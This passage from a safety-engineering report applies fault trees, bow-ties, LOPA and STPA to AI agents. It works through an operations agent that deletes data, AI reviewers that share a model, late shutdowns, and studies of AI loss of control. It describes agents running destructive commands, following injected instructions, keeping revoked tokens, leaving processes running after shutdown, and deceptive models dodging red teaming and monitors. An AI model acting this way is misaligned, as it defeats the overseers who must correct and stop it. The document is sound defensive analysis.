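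These multiplications are correct only if the two stages fail independently. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) addresses this problem for road tunnels, where fire suppression, smoke extraction and evacuation may rely on some of the same equipment. Jahanian divides the system into subsystems that do fail independently, then works out which safety functions remain for every combination of working and failed subsystems. The case study has 10 subsystems and therefore 1,024 combinations, so Jahanian uses logical rules to assign the consequences instead of judging each combination by hand.

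His approach would expose a shared subsystem in the agent's recovery. Suppose the rollback and the restoration both need the same login service, and this service is down 5% of the times the company needs it. Each stage might still fail only 1 time in 10 overall, but both would fail together at least 5% of the time. The company should then expect at least 0.5 unrecoverable losses a year instead of 0.1.

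### The bow-tie for the operations agent

The centre of the agent's bow-tie is "a destructive command executes". The left side shows why the agent might issue such a command. It may misread a request, mistake the production database for a test copy, follow hostile instructions in a file, or try to clear an error by deleting whatever caused it. The two AI reviewers and any permissions the company has withheld stand between these causes and the centre. On the right, the rollback and the offline copy stand between the centre and three outcomes: a short outage, a long outage and an unrecoverable loss.

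The fault tree's top event was the unrecoverable loss itself, which is now the worst of the consequences at the far right. If the analyst put that loss in the centre, the backups would move to the left as preventive barriers, and the right would contain only measures such as rebuilding records from customers' emails or paying compensation. A lawyer might prefer that version, but putting the execution of a destructive command in the centre is more useful to engineers, because they can still respond at that point.

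Bow-ties also record what weakens each barrier. Frempong-Kore and colleagues call these conditions escalation factors. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) calls them barrier decay mechanisms and draws them on side branches with their own safeguards. For example, an AI reviewer may receive a command too long to read in full, and a rule that rejects overlong commands would guard against this. Fatigue can weaken a human approver's review. Backups become a weaker barrier when nobody has tried to restore one for months, or when someone shortens the retention period to save money.

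The most serious escalation factor in the running example is an administrator credential that can delete the backups. This is easy to miss on the diagram because each barrier has its own box. Frempong-Kore and colleagues found the same problem at their dam, where an intruder with access to the control network might defeat the intrusion detection, feed in false readings and silence the operators' alarms. They recommend checking whether barriers share communications, login systems or software. For an agent, the analyst can check this by labelling each barrier with the credential, model and network it depends on.

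### Classifying an agent's barriers

It helps to sort an agent's barriers by what they act on, since two barriers that act on the same thing are more likely to fail for the same reason. For each barrier, the analyst should then ask whether the agent can change it, whether it acts in time, and how the company can check that it works. These questions correspond roughly to access security, functionality and auditability, three of the seven core attributes that AIChE lists for a protection layer.

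| Barrier | Acts on | Can the agent change it? | Does it act in time? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission scope | The agent's authority | Yes, if its credential can grant roles | Yes, it is in place before any command | Try forbidden operations with the agent's own credential |
| Authorization gate | A single tool call, under fixed rules | Yes, if it can edit the rules or reach the tool another way | Yes, before the call runs | Replay a set of forbidden calls after each rule change |
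| AI review | The content of a command | Yes, if it can alter the review settings or what the reviewer reads | Yes, if the command waits for the verdict | Plant realistic destructive commands and count approvals |
| Human approval | The decision to proceed | Indirectly, through what it tells the approver | Yes, if the command waits for the person | Mix planted requests with real ones |
| Rate limit | The number of actions in a period | Yes, if it can raise the limit or use a second account | No, if one call does all the damage | Send a burst of harmless calls |
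| Sandbox | The place where commands run | Yes, if it can edit the configuration | Yes, but only for effects inside it | Try to reach outside systems from within |
| Rollback | The state of the system after a change | Yes, if it can delete snapshots | Only if someone notices before the snapshots expire | Carry out rollbacks regularly |
| Offline backup | A separate copy of the data | No, if no credential in the agent's reach opens it | Yes, though restoration is slow | Restore a full copy to a spare system and compare |

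For most of these barriers, whether the agent can change them depends on how the company has set up its credentials, so the same product can be a strong barrier in one company and almost worthless in another. A rate limit also can't prevent damage done in a single call. By the founder's account, the PocketOS deletion took only one call, so even a limit of one call a minute would not have helped.

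A better limit would apply to the size of an action as well as the number of actions. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes such a limit in a system of agents that repairs network faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Before the agents act, the system estimates which services and customers a mistake would affect. If the estimated impact is above a threshold, it blocks the action and refers it to a person. The system also uses most of the other barriers in the table. Each agent has only the permissions its current task needs, tools run in sandboxes, and at the lower levels of autonomy a person must approve actions in advance. If the failure rate for one kind of incident rises too far, the agents automatically lose some autonomy for that kind.

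Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents and take unnecessary action in less than 5% of cases, with no visible effect on customers. He works for the company and doesn't give the number of incidents, so readers cannot calculate a probability of failure on demand from these results. The design also requires every action to be reversible. This is practical for router settings, which the system can save beforehand and restore. The operations agent sometimes has to delete old data permanently, which leaves only the offline copy.

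### Layers of protection analysis

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) asks whether the barriers against one particular accident are good enough. It is simpler than a full fault tree. Chemical engineers usually apply it after a hazard study has found a scenario that worries them, and CEP's *LOPA*, an article in a chemical engineering magazine, explains that they take one pair of cause and consequence at a time. The analyst estimates how often the initiating event happens and how often each layer fails when needed, and multiplies:

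event frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Here PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. In the running example the initiating event is a destructive command from the agent, which happens 1,000 times a year, and the layers are the two reviewers and the backup:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 events a year

The fault tree gave the same result because it uses the same arithmetic. LOPA adds a target and a set of rules about which barriers count. Suppose the company will accept one unrecoverable loss in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. The estimated rate is ten times that, so the company needs another layer with a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 or less. According to Process Improvement Institute's *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle*, the simple arithmetic is valid if analysts follow the rules, but it gives the risk only to an order of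 magnitude.

Analysts sometimes include two other kinds of probability, and both are easy to misuse. The first is the probability of an enabling condition, a state that must hold before the initiating event can lead to an accident but is neither a failure nor a safeguard. Suppose the company issues the administrator credential for only one hour a day, and the agent's mistakes are spread evenly over the day. The company should not divide the 1,000 destructive commands by 24 to account for the limited access, because a mistake made outside that hour can still do damage within it. For example, the agent might write a faulty clean-up script at noon, and the script might wait in a queue until the credential arrives at midnight. AIChE's guidance warns against this kind of reduction when a failure can lie dormant.

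A conditional modifier is a probability that applies after the release of something harmful, such as the chance that somebody is standing near a gas leak. At Lake Risevatnet, a modifier would have depended on the level of the river. For the operations agent, it might be the chance that the company can rebuild lost bookings from its payment provider's records. Companies should use conditional modifiers sparingly, because they can lower the estimated risk even when nobody has improved a barrier.

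### Only independent layers earn credit

A barrier counts as an independent protection layer only if it would work regardless of what started the accident and what happened to the other layers. Jahanian notes that the multiplication depends on both conditions. HSL (2016), from the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes these rules as a guard against dependent failures. Under them, a barrier that doesn't qualify may still be worth having, but the analyst leaves it out of the calculation.

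Suppose that both reviewers in the running example run on the same model. If that model doesn't recognise a command as destructive, it will probably miss it in both roles. The analyst therefore counts the two reviewers as one layer:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 event a year

This is ten times the original figure and 100 times the company's target, although neither reviewer has become less accurate. Adding a third reviewer on the same model would not lower it.

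The condition about the initiating event can reduce the company's credit further. If the agent runs on the same model as the reviewers, the misunderstanding that produced the command may also lead both reviewers to approve it. A strict analyst would then give the reviewers no credit. The backup also gets no credit if the agent's credential can delete it.

| Layers that earn credit | Calculation | Events a year |
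|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers and the backup | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.1 |
| One reviewer and the backup, because the reviewers share a model | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 |
| The backup alone, because the agent shares that model too | 1,000 × 0.01 | 10 |
| One reviewer alone, because the reviewers share a model and the agent's credential can delete the backup | 1,000 × 0.1 | 100 |

The higher figures show how much risk reduction the company can claim without evidence about how its barriers fail together, and are not predictions. Two reviewers on one model may well catch some of each other's misses, for instance because they have different instructions. If the second caught half of what the first missed, the company would have 0.5 unrecoverable losses a year, between the 0.1 for full independence and the 1 for a single layer. LOPA cannot express this partial credit. Jahanian advises analysts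 to use fault trees when they cannot ignore dependence between layers. Reliability engineers often quantify the dependence with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with the components redundant to it.

The all-or-nothing rule is crude, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that layers are independent. Malik's system, for example, requires "multiple independent model invocations" to agree before it takes a critical decision. If these are repeated calls to one model with the same input, they are not independent in LOPA's sense, and should count as one layer until someone has measured how often they are wrong together.

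### A human approver who reads only the agent's summary

The running example has no human approver, but the company could have ordinary software pick out the deletions and send them to a person for approval. Whether that person's judgment is independent of the language model depends on what the person reads, however independent a human approver may seem.

In the earlier booking example, the agent's command leaves out the condition "unpaid". If the agent hasn't noticed this mistake, its summary will probably say that the command cancels old unpaid bookings. The approver compares the summary with the request, finds that they match, and approves. The approver was careful, but the mistake that started the accident also kept the evidence of it out of the summary. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, requires a layer's effectiveness to be independent of the initiating event, and the approver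 does not meet that requirement for this mistake.

The same person may be a good barrier against a different mistake. If the agent decides to delete a table that it has wrongly identified as unused, its summary will probably name the table correctly, and an approver who knows the business can object. Primatech notes that a safeguard may count as a layer in one scenario and not in another, which is a good reason for LOPA to take one cause at a time.

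Suppose, for illustration, that the summary misdescribes 30% of destructive commands, and that the approver misses all of those and 1 in 10 of the rest. The probability of failure on demand is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. The approver therefore cuts the company's risk by a factor of less than 3, instead of the factor of 10 the company expected.

The 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England began when a petrol tank overflowed. According to an accident map from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the gauge that measured the tank's level had stuck repeatedly. The alarms took their signal from that gauge, so they were effectively disabled whenever it stuck. A separate high-level switch should have been an independent layer of protection, but it was in the wrong position. An approver who sees only the agent's summary depends on the agent in much the same way as those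 alarms depended on the gauge.

According to UKOPA (2025), the British association of pipeline operators, the British regulator concluded that overfill prevention should be fully automatic, to avoid common-cause failures through human error. The company in the running example could leave part of the job to a person if it changed what the person sees. Ordinary software could run the command on a copy of the database, then display the exact command, the name of the database and the number of rows that would change. An approver who expects 40 cancelled bookings and sees 11,000 doesn't need to trust the agent's account. The approver may still be tired or rushed, so the company should count this check as a layer of protection only after testing it with planted requests.

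### A published bow-tie for loss of control

Touzet and colleagues include a short bow-tie in their survey of risk techniques. Unlike a bow-tie from June 2026, it has no probabilities. Its top event is "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent." The causes are capabilities that emerge unexpectedly, rapid self-improvement, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. The preventive barriers are red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), limits on computing power, and tools for interpreting the model's internal workings. The consequences are that the AI pursues its own goals, acquires resources, and has a catastrophic effect on the world. The mitigating barriers are internationally coordinated shutdown, oversight by a person who takes part in decisions, and a prepared response to incidents.

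This example is only an illustration in a table, but it shows how hard it is to draw a good bow-tie for a broad danger. "Effective control" is too vague to define a top event. Red teaming and interpretability tools produce findings, which can prevent harm only if someone has the authority to delay or withdraw the model because of them.

Two of the barriers also fail the independence rule. A deceptively aligned model may behave well whenever it detects a test, which weakens the red teaming meant to stop it. Human oversight appears on the right of the diagram, after people have lost effective control. Oversight could still work if the loss is partial, for example if the agent ignores its operators but an engineer can disconnect the server. The diagram would be stronger if it named disconnecting the server as the barrier, because a company can check whether a disconnect switch exists, who may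 use it and whether the agent can reach it.

### Bow-ties drawn by developers

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who had worked on agents for users and tried to reduce the agents' risks. The developers came from different product teams, most often in customer support and information technology. In interviews of about an hour, each developer put one risk that their team had tried to reduce at the centre of a bow-tie, added causes and preventive barriers, then added consequences and mitigating barriers. The interviewer asked about the difficulties and trade-offs of each barrier.

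Fifteen developers made their agents more predictable with fixed workflows or restricted outputs. Fourteen checked the agent's actions or results, sometimes with a second model. Eleven filtered incoming or outgoing data, nine limited access to data and tools, and eight reduced or narrowed the set of tools. Only seven required a person to confirm or revise actions, and three used timeouts. Fourteen mentioned general engineering practices, a category that includes monitoring, testing, code review and backups, so the study has no separate figure for backups.

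Many of these barriers work by making the agent less capable. Twenty-two developers mentioned extra engineering work, and twelve mentioned a loss of performance. Thirteen said that mature barriers did not yet exist, and ten had trouble assessing the risks. Some barriers did not suit every agent. Two developers pointed out that some actions cannot be undone, and another could not provide a backup for every tool.

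Seventeen of the 35 worried that their barriers were inconsistent, often because the barriers relied on language models. One developer said that "you are introducing another point of failure". This is a fair warning about a checker whose approval replaces some other safeguard. It is too pessimistic about a reviewer with a veto, which can let more bad commands through only if people or other barriers become less strict because of it.

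All the developers worked for one company, described their own products and had already worked on risk, so other companies may well have fewer barriers. The counts show what developers mentioned in interviews, not whether any of it worked. The researchers asked what was difficult about each barrier, but their list had no question about whether two barriers relied on the same model, credential or source of information. A developer could therefore have completed the exercise carefully and still produced a diagram whose barriers would all fail together.

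## Hazards that arise without a failed component

The operations agent's fault tree and bow-tie diagram mostly list failures, such as a bad command, a reviewer that misses it, and a restoration that fails. But a barrier can also be useless when every part of it works as intended. Suppose the company keeps each backup for 30 days and compares its bookings with its accounts at the end of every quarter. Both settings are reasonable, but if the agent deletes some genuine bookings in January and the accountants notice in late March, the last backup that contained those bookings has already expired.

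### The objection to fault trees and bow-ties

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set aside fault trees, event trees and bow-ties because of hazards like this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These methods trace a loss to the failure of individual parts, and they assume a clear triggering event.
2. Some losses come from interactions between parts that all work, or from gradual drift that has no trigger.
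3. So these methods miss some losses.

The claim about failed parts fits how people usually draw the diagrams, but the diagrams can also include conditions that aren't failures. A basic event only has to be something that either happens or doesn't. The agent's fault tree already includes the credential's permission to delete the backups, which somebody may have granted on purpose. The claim about a triggering event is stronger, at least against bow-ties. If a company loosens its review rules a little every month, there may be no single moment for an analyst to put in the centre of the diagram.

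Some losses come from interactions, as the expired backups illustrate, but a fault tree can still include them. Once somebody has noticed the mismatch between the backups and the accounts, the analyst can add "nobody notices until the backups have expired" as another way for recovery to fail. Suppose this happens with 1 in 20 of the destructive commands that get past the reviewers. There are 10 such commands a year, so the company should expect 0.5 unrecoverable losses a year from this cause, five times the 0.1 from failed restorations. An analyst can add other design errors and delays in the same way.

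This reply works only after someone has found the problem, and building a fault tree does not lead the analyst to look for it. Drift is also awkward to represent, because a standard tree gives one probability for one version of the system over one period. The tree also cannot contain a loop in which an effect becomes one of its own causes. Fault trees are therefore a poor way to search for such hazards, but they remain a good way to combine and count the hazards that analysts have found by another method.

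### STPA in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for that search. It is based on the work of MIT professor Nancy Leveson, who treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. In STPA, a controller is any person, team or program that gives commands to something else. These commands are called control actions, and the information the controller gets back is called feedback.

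The analyst lists the losses that the company will not accept, then the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. For the operations agent, one hazard is that it can destroy bookings faster than anyone can stop it. The corresponding constraint is that someone or something must be able to stop the agent before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The analyst draws the **control structure**, a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback each controller gets. In the running example, the engineer on call can start and stop the agent, the reviewers can block its commands, and the agent sends commands to the database. Query results go back to the agent, while logs and alerts go to the engineer. Each controller acts on a process model, which is its picture of what it commands. If the engineer's dashboard lags by ten minutes, the engineer's process model is ten minutes out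 of date.

**Unsafe control actions.** For each command in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. The table lists them for the engineer's stop command.

| How the command becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The engineer lets the agent continue while it deletes genuine bookings |
| Giving it causes harm | The engineer stops the agent after it has deleted old records but before it has written their replacements |
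| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer stops the agent after it has deleted the bookings |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The engineer suspends the agent, but the suspension ends before anyone has corrected the faulty script |

**Loss scenarios.** The analyst then looks for explanations of each unsafe control action. Carlucci and colleagues ask why the controller might make a bad decision with correct feedback, why the feedback might be late or wrong, why a correct command might not arrive, and why it might arrive but not have the expected effect. The last two questions cover cases in which the controller did nothing wrong.

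### A stop command that arrives after the damage

One unsafe control action in Carlucci and colleagues' paper is an order to shut down an AI agent that comes too late. The shutdown itself works perfectly, but the company's safety team orders it only after the agent has produced something harmful.

The paper links four kinds of loss scenario to this case. The team may recognise the danger at once but have to wait for approval. The warning may sit in a queue. It may reach the team buried among thousands of routine messages. Or automated systems may already have picked up the harmful output and passed it on, so stopping the agent no longer contains the damage.

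Suppose the operations agent starts a faulty clean-up job that deletes 2,000 genuine bookings a minute. The alert reaches the engineer after 30 minutes. The engineer takes 10 minutes to understand it, a manager takes 15 to approve a shutdown, and the command takes 5 to have an effect. These delays add up to an hour, during which the job deletes 120,000 bookings. If the engineer could act without the manager's approval, the company would still lose 90,000.

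The constraint that the company needs is

time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver the command < time until the damage is unacceptable.

The alert may take longer than 30 minutes. Carlucci and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of a review delay of about 30 minutes for its internal coding agents, but that delay is counted from the end of an interaction. They also note that both OpenAI and Anthropic describe monitoring that happens after a session ends. Some internal agents work for hours or a whole day, so a review that waits for the end of the session could come long after the damage.

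However a company organizes its staff, they could not meet the constraint in a case like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds by the founder's account. The company has to change what the agent's commands do. Carlucci and colleagues propose slowing the agent down or holding back its output until the people and programs overseeing it catch up. For example, a database's delete command could hide the records immediately and let separate software remove them a day later. The engineer would then have a day to react, provided that the agent's credential cannot shorten the wait.

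A fault tree would miss this hazard if the analyst took the probability that "the stop command fails" from tests of the stop button, because the tree would then show an excellent barrier. The right basic event is "the damage is complete before the stop command takes effect", which has a probability close to 1 when a single fast command does the damage.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent where an AI system works much faster than the people overseeing it. The same problem exists at higher levels of control. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in a 2026 essay of the same name, Leveson warns that safety standards can take years to change and may fall behind the technology.

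### Missing owners in the public record

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA as one of three methods to study a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. They invented a generic developer and reconstructed its safeguards from public material, including the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and California's law on advanced AI, SB 53. The safeguards include automated monitoring, human code review, sandboxes for at least some agents, and a process for reporting incidents. The researchers wanted to know what could go wrong with these safeguards in place.

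For governance, the researchers used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for systems that exist only as a description of how they should operate. The analyst extracts every controller, command and feedback channel from the description, then looks for missing pieces. AI developers do not publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one from the public sources. It contains 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and they found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in it.

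The public sources are fairly detailed about day-to-day enforcement, such as access restrictions, sandboxes and code review. Most of the gaps there concern quantities, for example whether a 30-minute delay is short enough or whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. The sources are much thinner on who sets the policies. Four responsibilities have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may reach;
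- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries;
- pausing or restricting a model, or replacing it with a weaker but more trusted one;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

A related gap affects four barriers: access control, the list of permitted commands, the sandbox, and automated tests of security-relevant code. The sources describe what enforces each policy but not who writes it. Who writes it matters because a barrier is only as strict as its policy. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may approve a hundred small exceptions without anyone considering their combined effect.

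The researchers also report that the sources identify someone who can expand a model's deployment, by authorising temporary internal use before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it. This may be an overstatement, since their own table gives the executive in charge of safety the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. A narrower but still important gap remains, because none of the sources explicitly gives anyone the job of pulling back a model that is already in use.

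Carlucci and colleagues say that none of this shows that the owners are missing inside any company. A developer may have a competent person in each role and never mention it. The finding is most useful where the law requires the work, because outsiders should be able to check that somebody does it. The company in the running example could also apply it with little effort by writing down who may change the reviewers' instructions, the backup retention period and the agent's permissions, and who looks at all three together.

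### What STPA added

For the STPA, the researchers reduced the system to three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The controllers have seven control actions in total, and the researchers list 22 unsafe versions of these actions. A language model then generated about 250 loss scenarios. These proved too detailed for such a simple system, so another instance of the model grouped them into general types. The text gives the number of types as about 30, but the table lists 35.

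Several of these types matter for any agent with privileged access. A company may revoke a permission while the agent keeps working with a token it stored earlier. A shutdown may depend on the cooperation of the program being shut down. The agent may also have started other processes that continue after it stops. An engineer who tested only whether the stop button ends the main program would miss those processes.

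### Drift without a failure

The third method was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), a way to find harm that builds up through ordinary variation in people's work. The analyst describes a system as a set of activities and links them wherever the output of one affects another. Each activity has up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it uses, whatever regulates it, and its time limits. The analyst then asks what happens when several activities are at the lax end of their acceptable range at once.

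Carlucci and colleagues model four main activities: the developer assigns and submits work, the agent writes and runs code, tests and reviews determine whether the code is accepted, and a monitoring system checks for suspicious behaviour. Two background activities provide the computing infrastructure and set the policies. They derived four patterns from this model.

#### Correlated drift

The policy function is the most important part of the model because it affects all four main activities. It sets the coding standards, the agent's instructions and sandbox, the review requirements, and the thresholds for alerts. Over months, each of these may loosen for a sensible reason. Staff grant exceptions so that urgent work can proceed, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. The same pressures, such as the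 desire for productivity and weariness with false alarms, weaken all the barriers. Barriers that once caught problems the others missed may end up letting the same problems through.

The running example shows how quickly small changes add up. Suppose that drift doubles the frequency of destructive commands, the miss rate of each reviewer and the failure rate of recoveries. The company should then expect

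2,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 1.6 unrecoverable losses a year,

which is sixteen times the original 0.1. This calculation still treats the failures as independent once the rates have changed, so it leaves out any further tendency of the barriers to miss the same command.

A yearly check that each barrier exists would find nothing wrong, but the company would have to restore data from backup about 80 times a year instead of 10, and somebody who tracked that number would notice. Carlucci and colleagues recommend such measurements, including the number and age of permission exceptions, the volume of code per reviewer, and the time from an alert to a response. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of the figures could help an attacker.

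The direction of the drift is a plausible assumption. But a bad incident can make a company tighten everything at once, and the researchers' loss scenarios include overcorrection after an earlier failure. The shared policy function also lets one competent owner strengthen several barriers with a single decision.

#### The gap after a model upgrade

An upgrade can change the agent suddenly while the monitoring system remains tuned to the old model. The new model may make different mistakes or work faster than the monitoring system can follow, and the reviewers' measured miss rates would be out of date. This mismatch can occur when a developer lets staff use a model before testing is finished, a kind of early deployment that the public sources allow. Unlike drift, an upgrade happens on a known date, so a company can refuse to switch models until it has retested the reviewers.

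#### A codebase that absorbs the agent's mistakes

The agent reads the company's existing code before it writes more. As its work accumulates, more of the tests, documentation and examples of normal practice come from the agent itself. If it has a consistent bias, such as treating some security check as unnecessary, that bias can enter the tests that should detect it. This feedback is hard to represent in a fault tree because the output of one task becomes an input to the next.

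#### Explanations that steer the reviewer

The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may look for confirmation of it instead of judging the code independently. The human approver in the bow-tie analysis saw only the agent's summary, but this reviewer can be misled even with access to the code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would face this problem. One possible remedy is to show the reviewer the code and the original request first, and the explanation only after the reviewer has written down what the code appears to do.

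The monitoring system may not help the reviewer either, because it can produce its risk score after the company has accepted the code. The score can then only help people find the damage.

### How much weight the study can bear

FRAM is meant to model how people actually do their work, which an analyst has to observe. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, only published descriptions of how the work should happen. They can therefore show that the links between activities make drift possible, but not that it has occurred at any company or how severe it would be. They decline to rank their findings for the same reason.

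The results also depend on the analysts' judgement. The researchers acknowledge that other people could draw the system's boundary elsewhere, choose other controllers and find other hazards. For example, one of their eight hazards is that the agent acts faster than people can detect and stop it. Their tables link the safety team's late shutdown command to other hazards, including safeguards that do not match the model's abilities, but not to this one. Either choice is defensible, but a company that filtered the results by hazard could miss the late command when looking for problems of speed.

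Two of FRAM's assumptions cause further difficulties. It assumes that technology varies little, which is untrue of a language model, so the researchers had to override it. It also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would be untrue of an agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid the monitoring system. Because of this second assumption, the analysis covers little of what such an agent could do, although none of the four patterns requires one.

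The researchers report discarding two patterns. One, in which data leaked as a side effect of routine work, was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards. The other was a matter of ordinary software quality management.

### Other uses of STPA on AI systems

Three other papers apply STPA more narrowly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies all four steps to a published scenario in which an AI company does research with an agent it doesn't fully trust and wants to prevent the agent from leaking sensitive code. Mylius finds technical, human, organisational and operational causes, as well as missing feedback. He compares STPA with unstructured ways of looking for hazards and grants that other systematic methods might find the same causes, so it remains unclear how much STPA adds to a careful fault tree or HAZOP.

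To save later analysts some work, Barrett and colleagues compiled a table of ways in which an AI's characteristics could undermine each part of a simple control loop, where a human controls a system that contains an AI. In one example, an AI with goals of its own obeys a stop command only when the command doesn't interfere with those goals. An analyst can use the table as a list of prompts in the fourth step of STPA. The detailed work leaves out interactions between several agents, AI systems that act as controllers, and people who deliberately undermine the system. It would therefore cover control of the operations agent by the engineer but not by the AI reviewers. They did not compare STPA with other methods and do not claim that their framework is the best one.

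*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to something a company could enforce. In its example, an agent resolves calendar conflicts. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague about the appointment. The calendar and email tools both work correctly, but harm occurs because the agent passes private information from one to the other.

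Doshi and colleagues' version of STPA starts by identifying what the affected people value and treats each value as something they could lose, such as a user's privacy. The analyst then asks which behaviour would cause the loss and writes a requirement against it. Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements into exact rules: no email may contain information that is private to someone other than the recipient, and every change to an event must be followed by an email to each attendee. Software outside the agent would check every tool call and then block it, allow it, require a further call, or ask the user.

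To apply such rules, the software needs information on which data are private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues would require tools to carry labels with this information. They tested the idea in a formal model, and an automated search over sequences of limited length found leaks without the rules and none with them. This guarantee applies only to the model and depends on correct labels. The researchers have yet to build the software for a working agent.

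The approach works well for parts of the running example. A rule could require a fresh offline backup before any command that deletes a table, and the software could check this without understanding the agent's reasons. The approach would help less with the forgotten word "unpaid" in the booking example, because a valid command that cancels the wrong bookings may break no general rule. Doshi and colleagues favour agents with narrow tasks, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

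### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA produces long lists, which language models are good at filling in. Mylius argues that systematic methods make it easier to hand parts of the analysis to a model, because they divide the work into small tasks that a person can check. Carlucci and colleagues used models in all three of their analyses and reviewed the output, but they warn that a model's suggestions can influence which hazards people consider.

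In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that makes omissions harder. The language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it cannot skip one unnoticed. But it can still leave a controller or command out of the control structure, in which case the software creates no entries for it.

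The researchers gave the tool to five models and asked them to analyse an automatic braking system, a medical infusion pump and a landing system for drones. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Some of this difference may only reflect how finely each model divided the system, and a longer list is not necessarily better, as Carlucci and colleagues found with their 250 scenarios. The choice of model greatly affected the length of the analysis, but no human experts analysed the same systems for comparison, so the experiment does not show which model found the hazards that matter.

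Instructions can improve how a model does the work. On 20 requests designed to provoke errors such as invented safety standards or overconfident conclusions, 21 specific principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The improvement in rigor is encouraging, but a model that cites only real standards can still overlook a hazard.

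Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse itself. Two stronger models together produced text that matched all eight of the researchers' principles for governing such tools, while two weaker ones matched three. The models had the principles in their instructions and the scoring relied on keyword searches, which weakens this evidence. The weaker pair matched six principles when their instructions included none.

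The study did not test whether a model has the same blind spots as the system it analyses. Suppose the company asks the model behind its operations agent to list the agent's hazards. If that model doesn't recognise that shortening the retention period for backups can make a later mistake permanent, the agent may shorten it and the analysis may not mention the danger. Reviewers built on the same model may then approve the change. An omission from the analysis is in some ways worse than a reviewer's mistake, because a reviewer that misses one command may catch the next, but a hazard that was never listed may never get a barrier.

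A company could test whether its agent's model misses the hazards behind the agent's own incidents. It would take incidents in which the agent caused harm, remove the outcomes from the records, and ask several models, including the agent's own, and a few experienced engineers to identify the hazards from the system description alone. If the agent's model tends to miss hazards that the others find, the company should not rely on it for the analysis. The incidents must be ones the models could not have read about in training, or the test would measure memory.

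## Independence and common causes of failure

The estimate of 0.1 unrecoverable losses a year relies on multiplying the two AI reviewers' miss rates, each 1 in 10, which is valid only if their misses are statistically independent. Two reviewers can easily be independent in looser senses of the word without being statistically independent.

### What independence means

Two events A and B are statistically independent if

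P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

Two failures, A and B, are independent if learning that A happened does not change the probability of B, and dependent if it does. If the reviewers' failures are independent, the second reviewer misses 1 in 10 of the destructive commands that the first has missed, just as it misses 1 in 10 of all destructive commands.

Conditional independence is a weaker property. Two events are conditionally independent if they are independent once some further fact *x* is known:

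P(A and B | *x*) = P(A | *x*) × P(B | *x*).

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) uses two coins to show how events that are independent under each of two conditions can be correlated overall. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other, and the conditions are equally likely. Someone who knows the condition learns nothing about the second coin from the first. Someone who doesn't know it will see each coin land tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than 0.25, because a tail on the first coin makes the 60% condition more likely. Two reviewers' errors are correlated in the same way if some commands are harder to judge than others.

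Organisational separation concerns who controls a component. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades the independence of an auditor's owner separately from the independence of its technology. An outside firm with no stake in the company may still audit the company's agent with a second agent built on the same model, while a single team could own two reviewers that miss mostly different problems.

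Even components with unrelated weaknesses may not fail independently. One reviewer might approve a long command because it reads only the first part, and another might approve the same command because it doesn't recognise an obscure table name. If the longest commands also tend to involve the most obscure tables, the two reviewers will often wrongly approve the same commands.

### Common-cause, common-mode and cascading failures

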